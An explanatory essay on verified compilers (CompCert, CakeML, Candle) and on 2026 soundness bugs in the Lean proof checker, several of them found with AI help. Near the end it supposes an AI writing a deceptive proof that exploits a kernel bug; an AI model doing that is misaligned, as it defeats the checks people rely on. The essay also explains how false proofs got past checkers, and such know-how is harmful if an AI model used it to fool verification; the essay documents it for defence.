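The 2009 compiler had 14 passes, each making one kind of change, and used eight intermediate languages between C and assembly code. Leroy proved semantic preservation for each pass separately, meaning that the pass's output behaves like its input. Two passes that preserve behaviour also preserve it when run one after the other, so the separate proofs combine into a proof for all 14 passes.

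The proof for a single pass is usually a simulation argument. Think of a running program as a series of states, where a state consists of the current position in the code and the contents of the registers and memory. The prover defines a relation ~ that holds when a state of the original program corresponds to a state of the transformed one. In the simplest form, called lock-step simulation, the prover then shows that one step preserves the relation:

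If σ₁ → σ₁′ and σ₁ ~ σ₂, then σ₂ → σ₂′ for some σ₂′ with σ₁′ ~ σ₂′

The two steps must also produce the same inputs and outputs. Since the starting states correspond, the states after one step correspond, then those after two, and so on for the whole run. Some passes need a looser form, in which one original step corresponds to several new steps or to none. The prover must then rule out an endless series of original steps that correspond to no new steps. One can do this by finding a natural number that shrinks at every such step, because it can't shrink forever.

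Most of the ingenuity goes into choosing the relation, as register allocation shows. This step takes a program that can use any number of temporary variables and makes it use the processor's few registers instead. Suppose a program reads a number into t1, puts t1 + 1 into t2, puts 2 × t2 into t3 and prints t3. If the input is 5, the variables get the values 5, 6 and 12. A compiler can keep all three in one register, r, which holds 5, then 6, then 12.

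Leroy's relation requires a variable to equal the contents of its register only while the variable is live, meaning that the program may still read its current value. A relation that covered every variable would fail after the second step, when t1 is still 5 in the original program but r holds 6. The mismatch is harmless because the program never reads t1 again. Only t2 is live at that point, and both t2 and r are 6.

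Even simple optimizations can need long proofs. Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Monniaux and Six (2021) report in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* that CompCert does this in about 560 lines, and that the proof takes about 2,100. In 2009, the whole development was 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq) and had taken about three person-years. Proofs made up 76% of the lines, the compiler itself 14% and the definitions of the languages 10%. In a later talk, *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) put the totals at 50,000 lines and four person-years.

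### Checking the register allocator

Leroy didn't prove every part of CompCert directly. One example is register allocation, the step that determines which variables can share a register. This is a graph-colouring problem in which each variable is a point and a line joins any two variables that are live at the same time. Each colour stands for a register or a place in memory, and joined points must have different colours. Finding a good colouring is hard, and programs do it with complicated rules of thumb, but a finished colouring is easy to check by going through the lines one at a time.

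In the 2009 version, an unproved OCaml program computed the colouring. A small checker, written and proved correct in Coq, then checked that variables live at the same time were in different places, that no variable used a register something else needed at that moment, and that whole numbers and floating-point numbers were in the right kinds of register. If any check failed, compilation stopped.

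Suppose the example program printed t1 + t3 at the end. The right answer would be 5 + 12 = 17. A buggy allocator that still kept all three variables in r would produce code that prints 12 + 12 = 24. The checker would reject this proposal because t1 and t2 are now live at the same time and share a register.

This is translation validation with a proved checker. The checker must satisfy:

Validate(S, C) = true ⇒ S ≈ C

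where S ≈ C means that C preserves the behaviour of S. Now take any compiler, however unreliable, and return its output only when the checker accepts it. Leroy shows that the combination satisfies the same theorem as a compiler proved directly. This saves work as long as the checker is simpler than the program it checks. A price of the method is that the checker will sometimes reject correct output, because no program can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

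According to CompCert's website, version 2.0 of June 2013 introduced a new register allocator that also relies on checking results afterwards. Monniaux and Six use the same method to copy the first round of a loop in front of the loop. Their unproved program returns the new code and a list showing which original instruction each new one came from, so the checker only has to compare instructions in pairs instead of working out the correspondence itself. A bug in the unproved program can make the compiled code slower or stop the compilation, but it can't make the code wrong.

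### What CompCert's users still have to trust

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines every part of the compiler outside the proof and reviews the bugs found in each. It also covers two experimental offshoots of CompCert, one of them for the KVX chip.

CompCert's proof depends on Coq's proof-checker kernel, in which developers have found about one critical bug a year. One bug in its fast evaluator let users prove a false statement by using a data type with more than 255 cases. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would hit such a bug by accident and unknowingly prove a false theorem about their compiler. That seems right for honest developers, but someone who wanted Coq to accept a false proof could look for such a bug.

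CompCert also adds axioms, which are statements that Coq accepts without proof. Three are standard principles of logic, such as "every statement is either true or false", and logicians have shown that they don't lead to contradictions in Coq. Other axioms state that certain OCaml functions exist, including the register allocator. These are riskier because a mathematical function always returns the same result for the same input, while an OCaml function can keep a hidden counter and return a different result each time. Monniaux and Boulmé wrote a short program that calls such a function twice and compares the results. Coq proves that the comparison returns "true", but the program returns "false" when it runs. They doubt that CompCert contains a mistake like this, although they couldn't rule it out for the register allocator.

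A tool called the extractor translates CompCert's Coq functions into OCaml code, which the OCaml compiler turns into an executable. CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, so the extractor has had little testing, but Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that made CompCert produce wrong code. If the OCaml compiler contained a backdoor like Thompson's, the backdoor could end up in CompCert despite the proof.

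At the other end, unproved code converts the C source into the form that the theorem covers. CompCert's developers added a proved parser in 2014 and a proved type checker in 2015, but the steps around them remain unproved. In one bug, a program had two arrays called t, the first of three bytes and the second of four. A new array was supposed to be as big as the second, but CompCert made it as big as the first. Writing four bytes to the new array would have overrun it, although the source code was correct.

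Most of the bugs were in the last stage. The proved part of CompCert outputs a list of instructions in memory. Unproved OCaml code then expands some of them, such as "copy this block of data", into sequences of real processor instructions and prints the result as text. On four kinds of processor, the expansion for copying data mishandled a case where two values shared a register, and CompCert silently produced wrong code. In the KVX version, the printing code wrote "and" where the instruction was "not-and". GCC or a similar tool assembles and links the text into an executable, so that tool is also in the TCB. For some processors, AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, offers a tool that compares the final executable with CompCert's output.

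The theorem also depends on models of C and of the processor, and proving it doesn't show that those models are right. The KVX processor has an instruction that tries to read memory and returns 0 if the address is invalid. The model also returned 0 for addresses just past the end of an array, where the real chip returns whatever is stored there, and all the proofs still succeeded. Elsewhere, the models didn't list all the registers that certain instructions overwrite. No compiled program seems to have been affected, but a developer could have added an optimisation, proved it correct and got a compiler that produced wrong code. In CompCert's model of C, every program also has unlimited memory, so an optimiser could in theory delete a check for running out of it.

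None of the bugs came from the proved parts, the axioms or the extractor. Monniaux and Boulmé remark that academics nevertheless give the axioms and the extractor a lot of attention. They would rather see people test the assembly model against real processors and test the printing code one instruction at a time, and the bug record supports this preference.

### Random testing

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith, a program they wrote to generate random C programs and used for three years. They compiled each random program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, they had probably found a compiler bug. Csmith had to avoid undefined behaviour, because correct compilers can produce different results for programs that contain it.

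They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently compiled others wrongly. In CompCert, they found six bugs in the unproved front end that produced wrong code. In one, a function that should have returned 1 returned 0 because CompCert treated a signed comparison as unsigned. Two more bugs produced instructions with numbers too big for the 16 bits available. The model of the processor omitted this limit, but the assembler rejected the instructions. They also found a handful of crashes.

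Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimiser, though they had found many in the optimiser of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, they had tested CompCert's development version for six CPU-years without finding any wrong code, a result they called "apparent unbreakability". After version 2.0 was released, a member of the team ran another million random programs through CompCert without finding a problem, and then a million more through version 2.1 with heavy inlining.

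These results are good evidence for the proof, but the bug counts exaggerate the difference between the compilers. The team spent most of its time on GCC and LLVM, whose developers fixed bugs quickly. In the later tests, GCC with its optimiser off miscompiled only one of the first million programs and none of the second million. A cautious user could turn off GCC's optimiser, though the compiled programs would run much more slowly. In 2011 Csmith also generated no floating-point arithmetic, which makes up most of the work in machine learning. CompCert had no full proof for floating-point arithmetic until 2012.

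The study is also relevant to double-compiling. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program, although Knight and Leveson had found that independently written programs often fail on the same inputs. Yang's group suggests that compilers are less prone to shared failures because most of their bugs are in code that works on internal representations of the program, and each compiler has its own representations.

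Fifteen years later, people were still finding bugs in the outer parts of CompCert. The release notes for version 3.17 of February 2026, which NewReleases reposted as *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.17*, list fixes to how the front end handled `switch` statements and calculated constants, and a fix for unsupported addresses in some code for 64-bit ARM processors.

CompCert's users give up some speed in their compiled programs in return for the proof. In Leroy's 2009 tests, code compiled with CompCert ran more than twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code, but 7% slower than code compiled at GCC's first level of optimisation and 12% slower than at its second. Leroy wrote the small test suite for the purpose and warned against drawing firm conclusions from it. Monniaux and Six report that the difference still put off users in less critical fields. When developers adapted seL4, an operating-system kernel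 with its own correctness proof, to compile with CompCert, the compiled kernel was too slow.

CompCert is at less of a disadvantage in aviation, where engineers often turn off most optimisations to make compiled code easier to certify. In March 2026, CompCert's website announced that the compiler had qualified for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time a manufacturer could count the use of a particular compiler towards the certification of critical avionics software. The announcement called the qualification "a huge effort".

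### How CakeML compiles itself inside the logic

CompCert's theorem is about functions in Coq, but users run an executable that the extractor and the OCaml compiler made from those functions. CakeML's developers closed this gap by having the compiler compile itself inside a proof assistant.

CakeML is based on a large part of Standard ML, a functional language. The developers wrote its compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, a proof assistant, and proved that the machine code it produces is compatible with the behaviour of the source program. They also verified the parser and the type checker.

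CakeML also has a tool that turns a function defined in HOL4 into a CakeML program, together with a proof that the program computes the function. The developers applied it to the compiler function and got a CakeML program, P. HOL4 then evaluated the compiler function on P by logical deduction, which produced a theorem of the form "compile(P) = these bytes". The compiler's correctness theorem implies that the bytes behave like P. Since P computes the compiler function, the bytes are a correct compiler.

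CakeML removes the extractor and the OCaml compiler from the TCB. It also removes the unproved front end, the printing code and the external assembler, because it has a proved parser and produces machine code directly. A backdoor like Thompson's can't pass from one CakeML executable to the next, because the build doesn't use an earlier one. An attacker would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem by subverting either HOL4 or the machine it runs on.

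Running a compiler by deduction is slow. *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025) describes a faster method of calculating inside HOL4 and reports that it runs the main part of the CakeML compiler about ten times faster. The method adds code to HOL4's proof-checker kernel. The researchers had proved a nearly identical version sound in another proof assistant, but HOL4's users have to trust that the small changes did not make it unsound.

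The CakeML theorem still depends on HOL4's kernel, the definition of the CakeML language and the models of the processors. It also allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory. This is more realistic than CompCert's assumption of unlimited memory, but it means that the program may not finish. The project has taken far more people than CompCert's first version did. Its website lists more than fifty contributors, and its publication list has 58 papers from 2012 to 2026. One of them, from 2019, describes running compiled code on a processor whose design the researchers had also verified.

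### Candle

HOL Light is a proof assistant written in OCaml, with a small kernel that checks proofs. Candle is a version of it that runs on CakeML. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) describe a proof that the system is sound down to its machine code, meaning that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses.

In HOL Light, a theorem is a value of a special type that only the kernel can create. Users write their own programs to search for proofs, and OCaml's type checker stops those programs from making up theorems. However, some OCaml features bypass the type checker, so a user could still forge a theorem. Candle's soundness theorem covers the whole system, including code that users enter while it is running. Candle compiles that code with a built-in copy of the CakeML compiler.

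A user's program can still print text that looks like a theorem, so the soundness theorem covers only what the kernel sends through its own output channel. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, a user calls a kernel function to print a theorem and its logical context on this channel. By default, the channel's output appears on the same screen as everything else. Anyone who wants to rely on the guarantee against a dishonest prover needs to send that output somewhere separate, which means editing a C file and rebuilding the program.

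That file shows what must still be trusted. Candle's input and output go through a little C code, so an ordinary C compiler is still in the TCB, along with the operating system and the processor. The context must also be checked, since a user who adds a false axiom can prove anything from it. Because no logic of this kind can prove its own consistency, the soundness proof has to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists.

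### GPU and tensor code

Neither compiler produces code for GPUs. CompCert supports ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors, and CakeML supports six kinds of CPU. Adding GPU support would take more than describing new instructions, because a GPU kernel runs thousands of threads at once and CompCert's theorem covers only single-threaded programs. On NVIDIA's hardware, a verified compiler would also have to pass its output through NVIDIA's closed translator or rely on a model of a machine language that NVIDIA doesn't fully document. Researchers have extended CompCert's proof to KVX, an unusual chip architecture, but they had private documentation from the manufacturer.

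Verified compilers can already handle matrix code on ordinary processors. One of Monniaux and Six's examples multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. The code CompCert originally produced recalculated the addresses of matrix entries on every pass through the innermost loop. With their proved optimisations, the program calculates the unchanging parts of those addresses once, before the loop. They report that this greatly narrows the speed gap with code from ordinary optimising compilers, though that code is still far slower than a GPU.

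Floating-point arithmetic is harder to handle, because CompCert's semantic preservation theorem requires the compiled program to print exactly the same digits as the source program. Fast GPU code breaks this rule when it splits a long sum among many threads, because the order of the additions changes. Even on a CPU, many C compilers replace a × b + c with a single instruction that rounds once instead of twice. CompCert uses that instruction only when the programmer asks for it.

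Under Leroy's weaker property, if the definition of the source language allows several orders of addition, the compiled program may use any one of them. *Icing* (2019), by CakeML's researchers, takes a similar approach to optimisations that treat floating-point arithmetic as if it were exact. But a definition that allows every order can allow very inaccurate answers, such as 0 for the sum of 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1, so somebody would still have to prove a limit on the error.

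For now, verified compilers are more useful for the programs that check a GPU's work. Freivalds' check on whole numbers would suit CakeML. An auditor could write it as a function in HOL4, prove the bound on missed errors there, and compile it inside the logic. CakeML's researchers already build verified checkers for the answers of large, unverified search programs. Their recent checkers cover problems including graph colouring (2026) and binarized neural networks (2025), whose weights each take one of two values.

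## The Lean proof checker and its bugs in 2026

The theorems about CompCert and CakeML are only as reliable as Coq and HOL4, the programs that checked them. In the summer of 2026, AI models became good enough at finding flaws in such programs that this dependence became a practical worry. The best-documented case is Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians and reports that its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code. Researchers have also used Lean for proofs about machine-learning code.

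AI models now write Lean proofs that are too long for anyone to read in full, so anyone who accepts one is relying on the checker. People spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and it came to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Two ways to build a proof checker

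Robin Milner developed one design in the 1970s for a proof assistant called LCF, and created the programming language ML to support it. In ML a programmer can define a type of data and hide its workings, so that the rest of the program can make values of that type only by calling certain functions. Milner made "theorem" such a type. Each function that makes a theorem applies one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A", and returns the theorem "B". A user's program can search for a proof in any way, because every theorem it produces must have come from these functions. The system can discard the steps as it goes, so it never has to store a proof. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle all follow Milner's design, as does Candle, the verified version of HOL Light.

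Lean stores its proofs, an idea that goes back to Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath system of the late 1960s wrote out every proof in full. A proof assistant meets what logicians now call the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proofs that a small, separate program can check, which lets a sceptic write a new checker.

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a member of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, and returns them in the opposite order. The proof-checker kernel works out the type of the result and confirms that it is "B and A". Lean has a statement called False, which is a type with no members. Every statement follows from False, so a bug that lets someone produce a member of it lets them prove any statement, true or not. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement,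 and people who look for soundness bugs usually try to prove False.

In Milner's design, the user's code runs alongside the kernel, and only the programming language separates them. OCaml doesn't separate them completely, so a user of HOL Light could forge a theorem. A stored proof avoids this problem because somebody can copy it to another machine and check it there after the code that made it has stopped running. But stored proofs can be large. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 takes up 61.6 GB when written out for checking.

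### Nested inductive types

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book by Chris Bailey, describes Lean's kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The size of that minimum depends on the logic, and Lean's logic has many features.

Users define most of their data as inductive types, by listing the ways to build a member. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel uses this list to generate a rule for reasoning about the type, which for natural numbers is ordinary proof by induction. Some definitions would lead to a contradiction, so the kernel must check each one before accepting it.

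A nested inductive type refers to itself from inside another type. For example, a tree can be defined as a node that holds a list of trees. Lean's kernel rewrites such a definition by adding an auxiliary type for "list of trees" alongside the tree. It then generates the reasoning rules for this simpler pair and copies them back to the original type. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, finds the theory plausible but says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that the implementation involves "some hairy bookkeeping".

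Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history, and Mario Carneiro had shown that its logic was consistent if a certain form of set theory was. Lean 4 extended that logic. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), Carneiro explains that most of the additions were just abbreviations, but that the earlier proof did not cover nested inductive types or a new rule for records. He calls this a "cautionary tale" about how people make mistakes in both theory and code, even when they set out to improve on an older system.

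### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive computer searches have never found an exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, which Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported a bug, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

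The bug was in how the kernel rewrote nested inductive types. A type can take parameters that its data never use. Such parameters disappeared when the kernel created the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked that they had the right type. An attacker could use a parameter of the wrong type to get the kernel to accept a proof of False. De Moura classes this as an implementation bug and says the theory has no hole. Ordinary users would not have run into it, because Lean's front end, which turns what people write into complete expressions, performs the missing check. Triggering the bug required a program that passed its definition directly to the kernel.

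Nanoda did check those parameters, but it accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. It failed to check a type's name in expressions that pick out one field of a record. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and Bailey had fixed it, a week before the report about Lean's kernel. In Kumar's proof, the official kernel failed to inspect an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find this bug around that time.

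A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel. Carneiro is writing it in Lean together with a proof that it implements Lean's logic correctly. But its code for inductive types is a port of the official code, and the proof didn't yet cover that part. De Moura thinks trying to finish the proof would have exposed the bug.

The two checkers that shared code also shared a bug, as Knight and Leveson's experiments gave reason to fear, and the two that didn't share code had different bugs. This supports using independent checkers, and de Moura concludes that they still work if people keep them up to date. Two unrelated bugs are unlikely to let the same honest mistake through, but someone looking for a false proof can combine one bug from each checker. Wheeler argued for repeating diverse double-compiling with more compilers because each one gives an attacker more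 work, but AI is now making this kind of work much easier.

Some people responded by suggesting that Lean stop users' programs from sending definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could still bypass the front end by writing a false proof straight into Lean's compiled files or altering the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process.

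### The bugs that followed

The soundness bug that Kumar's proof exploited was the second in about a week. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records the fix on 22 July. To exploit Hulin's bug, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it would have had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs, which first moves the proof to a separate process.

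Lean's developers then looked for more bugs with help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using an AI model specialised in cybersecurity that found further programming mistakes in the kernel. De Moura lists six fixes, along with three changes that made the kernel stricter in general. Ordinary use of Lean could not trigger any of these mistakes either. Nanoda rejected all the false proofs that the mistakes would have led the official kernel to accept. A second postmortem, covering the whole bug hunt, followed on 24 August.

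In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean's editor marked with the usual blue ticks. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, says explicitly that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel.

Lean can settle some statements by calculation. Normally the kernel does the calculation itself, one logical step at a time. This can be slow, so users can instead have Lean compile the calculation to machine code and run it, which is called native evaluation. Lean then records the answer as an axiom, which adds the compiler and the runtime to the theorem's TCB.

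Ilunga's team found a function for extracting part of a text whose compiled version didn't match its logical definition. When the part starts extremely far beyond the end of the text, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. By computing the same part both ways, the team proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. Monniaux and Boulmé had worried about a similar mismatch in CompCert, between Coq's axioms about OCaml functions and what those functions do. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

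A careful reader would have spotted the trick by using Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem. Most theorems in Mathlib rely on at most three standard axioms, but this "proof" also relied on a fourth, which came from native evaluation. External checkers can't confirm such an axiom because they have no access to Lean's compiler. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore advises people who need external checking to avoid native evaluation.

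### Is there too much in the kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, sharply criticized Lean's design two days after Gopinathan's report. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares a stored proof to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown. When Lean's kernel failed in July, the stored proof didn't help. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

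Paulson also blames the size of the kernel. Lean's kernel contains rules for inductive types, including nested ones, and Coq's contains rules for pattern matching and recursive functions, which have caused several soundness bugs. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL start with a little logic and a little theory of functions, and their developers derive everything else. To get the natural numbers, for instance, one can take a set that contains a zero and is closed under a successor operation, and prove that it has a smallest subset with the same two properties. Induction then follows as a theorem. A mistake in a derivation like this makes the derivation fail, whereas a mistake in a built-in rule can produce a false theorem. Paulson admits that deriving things is "like breaking rocks", and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few.

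The evidence supports him on the size of the kernel. The July bug was in exactly the kind of feature he complains about, and Lean 3, whose logic was simpler, had no reported soundness bugs. That comparison is somewhat biased towards Lean 3, since nobody was searching its kernel with a 2026 AI model. Lean's developers seem to have accepted his point, as they are now simplifying the logic that the kernel implements, and one of them, Arthur Adjedj, is working on simpler kernels.

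Two days after Paulson published his complaint about independent checkers, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the newly found kernel bugs. That is evidence that an independently written checker helps, but it doesn't quite refute the complaint. The bugs came from people who were examining the official kernel and weren't trying to find a false proof that would also get past nanoda, and Kumar's proof did get past both checkers.

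Stored proofs also have an advantage that Paulson's comparison to a spare car leaves out. People who receive a 13-million-line proof from somebody else's AI can check it without running the AI's code alongside the kernel. With Milner's design, they would have to rely on the programming language to contain that code, or build a system like Candle, whose soundness theorem covers code that users enter.

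### Con-leche and con-ron

By the end of July, Breitner had decided that Lean needed a checker with a proof of its own soundness. Carneiro had been working for years on Lean4lean, which was meant to become one, but the theory wasn't finished. On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build something less ambitious, a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory. This method checks each output instead of proving the program correct, so it gives no general guarantee about the checker, but each proof the checker accepts comes with evidence that the proof is valid.

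After a few weeks it could handle a large part of Mathlib, but it was too slow. It had to build and carry around set-theoretic statements for everything it did, and repeat checks to get enough information to justify the next step. Breitner called this extra work the "certification tax" and gave up on the approach.

The part of it that survived is a tool that rebuilds any inductive type, including nested ones, from a few very basic types and proves that the rebuilt version obeys the right rules. Paulson recommends this kind of laborious work, and here an AI model did most of it.

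Breitner then had Claude write con-leche, a checker in Lean with a proof that covers every run. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) credits both the program and the proof to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable and Claude Opus, "under heavy supervision" by Breitner. Lean has included con-leche since version 4.35.0, released in October 2026.

The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each member of the type. The type False has no members, so the model assigns it the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the model would have to assign that proof an element of the empty set, which has none. Con-leche therefore never accepts a proof of False. The same argument covers bugs in con-leche's code and flaws in the rules of Lean's logic,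 as long as they affect something con-leche accepts.

Con-leche is also faster than the official kernel, which is unusual for verified software. It executes 31% fewer instructions when checking all of Mathlib, and the check takes about 100 seconds with eight threads.

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so relying on con-leche because of doubts about the official kernel is somewhat circular. But for con-leche's theorem to be false, the official kernel would need a bug, and the proof Claude wrote would have to exploit it. Monniaux and Boulmé thought it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit a bug in Coq, and the same reasoning applies here. It would be weaker if one suspected the AI of writing a deceptive proof, but Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The official kernel also has to check only this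 one proof correctly, and other checkers can check it too.

There could also be bugs in Lean's compiler or in the runtime, including its library for very large numbers, and con-leche's proof doesn't cover either. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. With Aeneas, a tool for proving things about Rust programs in Lean, he got a proof that the Rust version, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A proof that passes both programs could still be wrong, but probably only if Lean's compiler or runtime and Rust's had the same error. Users of con-ron also depend on Aeneas to represent the Rust program correctly. Candle's theorem goes further and covers the machine code. De Moura wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler as well.

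Users can now check a project with a single command that runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and the official kernel. The command also runs a copy of the official kernel with extra protection against memory corruption, which stops the program when it detects damage instead of risking a wrong answer. De Moura warns that this approach won't scale to the largest AI-written projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines.

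### Why something has to be assumed

Con-leche's theorem assumes that set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that nobody can eliminate assumptions of this kind altogether.

Gödel showed that any system of logic that can handle basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check can express a sentence G that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". If the system had a proof of G, a machine could check that proof. The system can carry out the machine's calculation, so it could also prove "this system has a proof of G". That is the opposite of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G.

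The argument in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out within the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove "this system is consistent", it could combine the two and prove G. But a consistent system can't prove G, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

A useful soundness proof for a Lean checker has to either assume something Lean can't prove or cover less than all of Lean. Suppose somebody proved in Lean, without any extra assumption, that a checker accepts every valid Lean proof and never accepts a proof of False. That would be a proof in Lean that Lean is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a proof could exist only if Lean were inconsistent, and in that case Lean could prove anything, so the proof would be worthless.

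Con-leche's proof follows Carneiro's translation of Lean's logic into set theory. *Lean4Lean* explains that the translation needs ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. The translation needs them because Lean arranges its types in levels, each a member of the next, and every level requires a large enough set. Logicians have shown that a contradiction in this set theory would also produce one in Lean, so a weaker assumption wouldn't be enough.

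Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and set theorists have studied inaccessible cardinals for about as long. That record doesn't prove consistency, but an engineer listing what might go wrong could reasonably put an inconsistency last.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker would accept a valid proof of a statement that nobody intended. Lean's arithmetic makes it easy to write such a statement by accident. Every function in Lean has to return a result of its declared type for every input, so subtracting one natural number from another has to return a natural number, even when the usual answer would be negative. Lean's designers therefore made 3 − 5 equal to 0.

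Suppose an auditor wants to verify a program that checks a GPU's matrix products. The auditor writes the specification in natural numbers, and it lets the program accept a result only if the correct value minus the returned value is 0 for every entry. In the earlier example of Freivalds' check, the correct entry was 50 and the GPU returned 51. In Lean, 50 − 51 is 0 for natural numbers, so a program can accept this wrong matrix and still meet the specification. A few quick tests might suggest that the specification works, because it does rule out values that are too low, such as 49, which gives a difference of 1. No proof checker would catch the mistake, because it is in the specification and the proof is valid.

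*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean mathematics blog Xena Project, sets out four questions to ask before believing that a Lean file proves a theorem. The post responds to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

The first question is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. The post gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the theorem impossible to prove. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous because the statement can still be proved.

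In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper.

A short statement can rest on many definitions. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library, and the Xena Project's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them all. The author argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that the theorem has a proof. That makes sense here, because a list with a group missing would be false and Lean wouldn't accept a proof of it. A proof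 is much weaker evidence for a software specification, because a careless specification tends to be too easy to satisfy.

Next, somebody has to check that the code compiles. When the author tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, which was enough.

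The third question is whether the code proves the statement it appears to prove. Lean lets users change its notation, so a malicious file could display a famous conjecture but prove something trivial. The standard defence is a tool called comparator. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the suspicious code in a sandbox and exports the finished proof. Outside the sandbox, it then checks that the proof is valid and that it proves the statement in the trusted file. The Lean Language Reference recommends this for any proof that might be malicious, and it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

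The last question is whether the proof itself is valid, which is where the kernels come in.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. By the next day, it had passed all four tests, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools had matched its statement with the one in Mathlib. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the proof.

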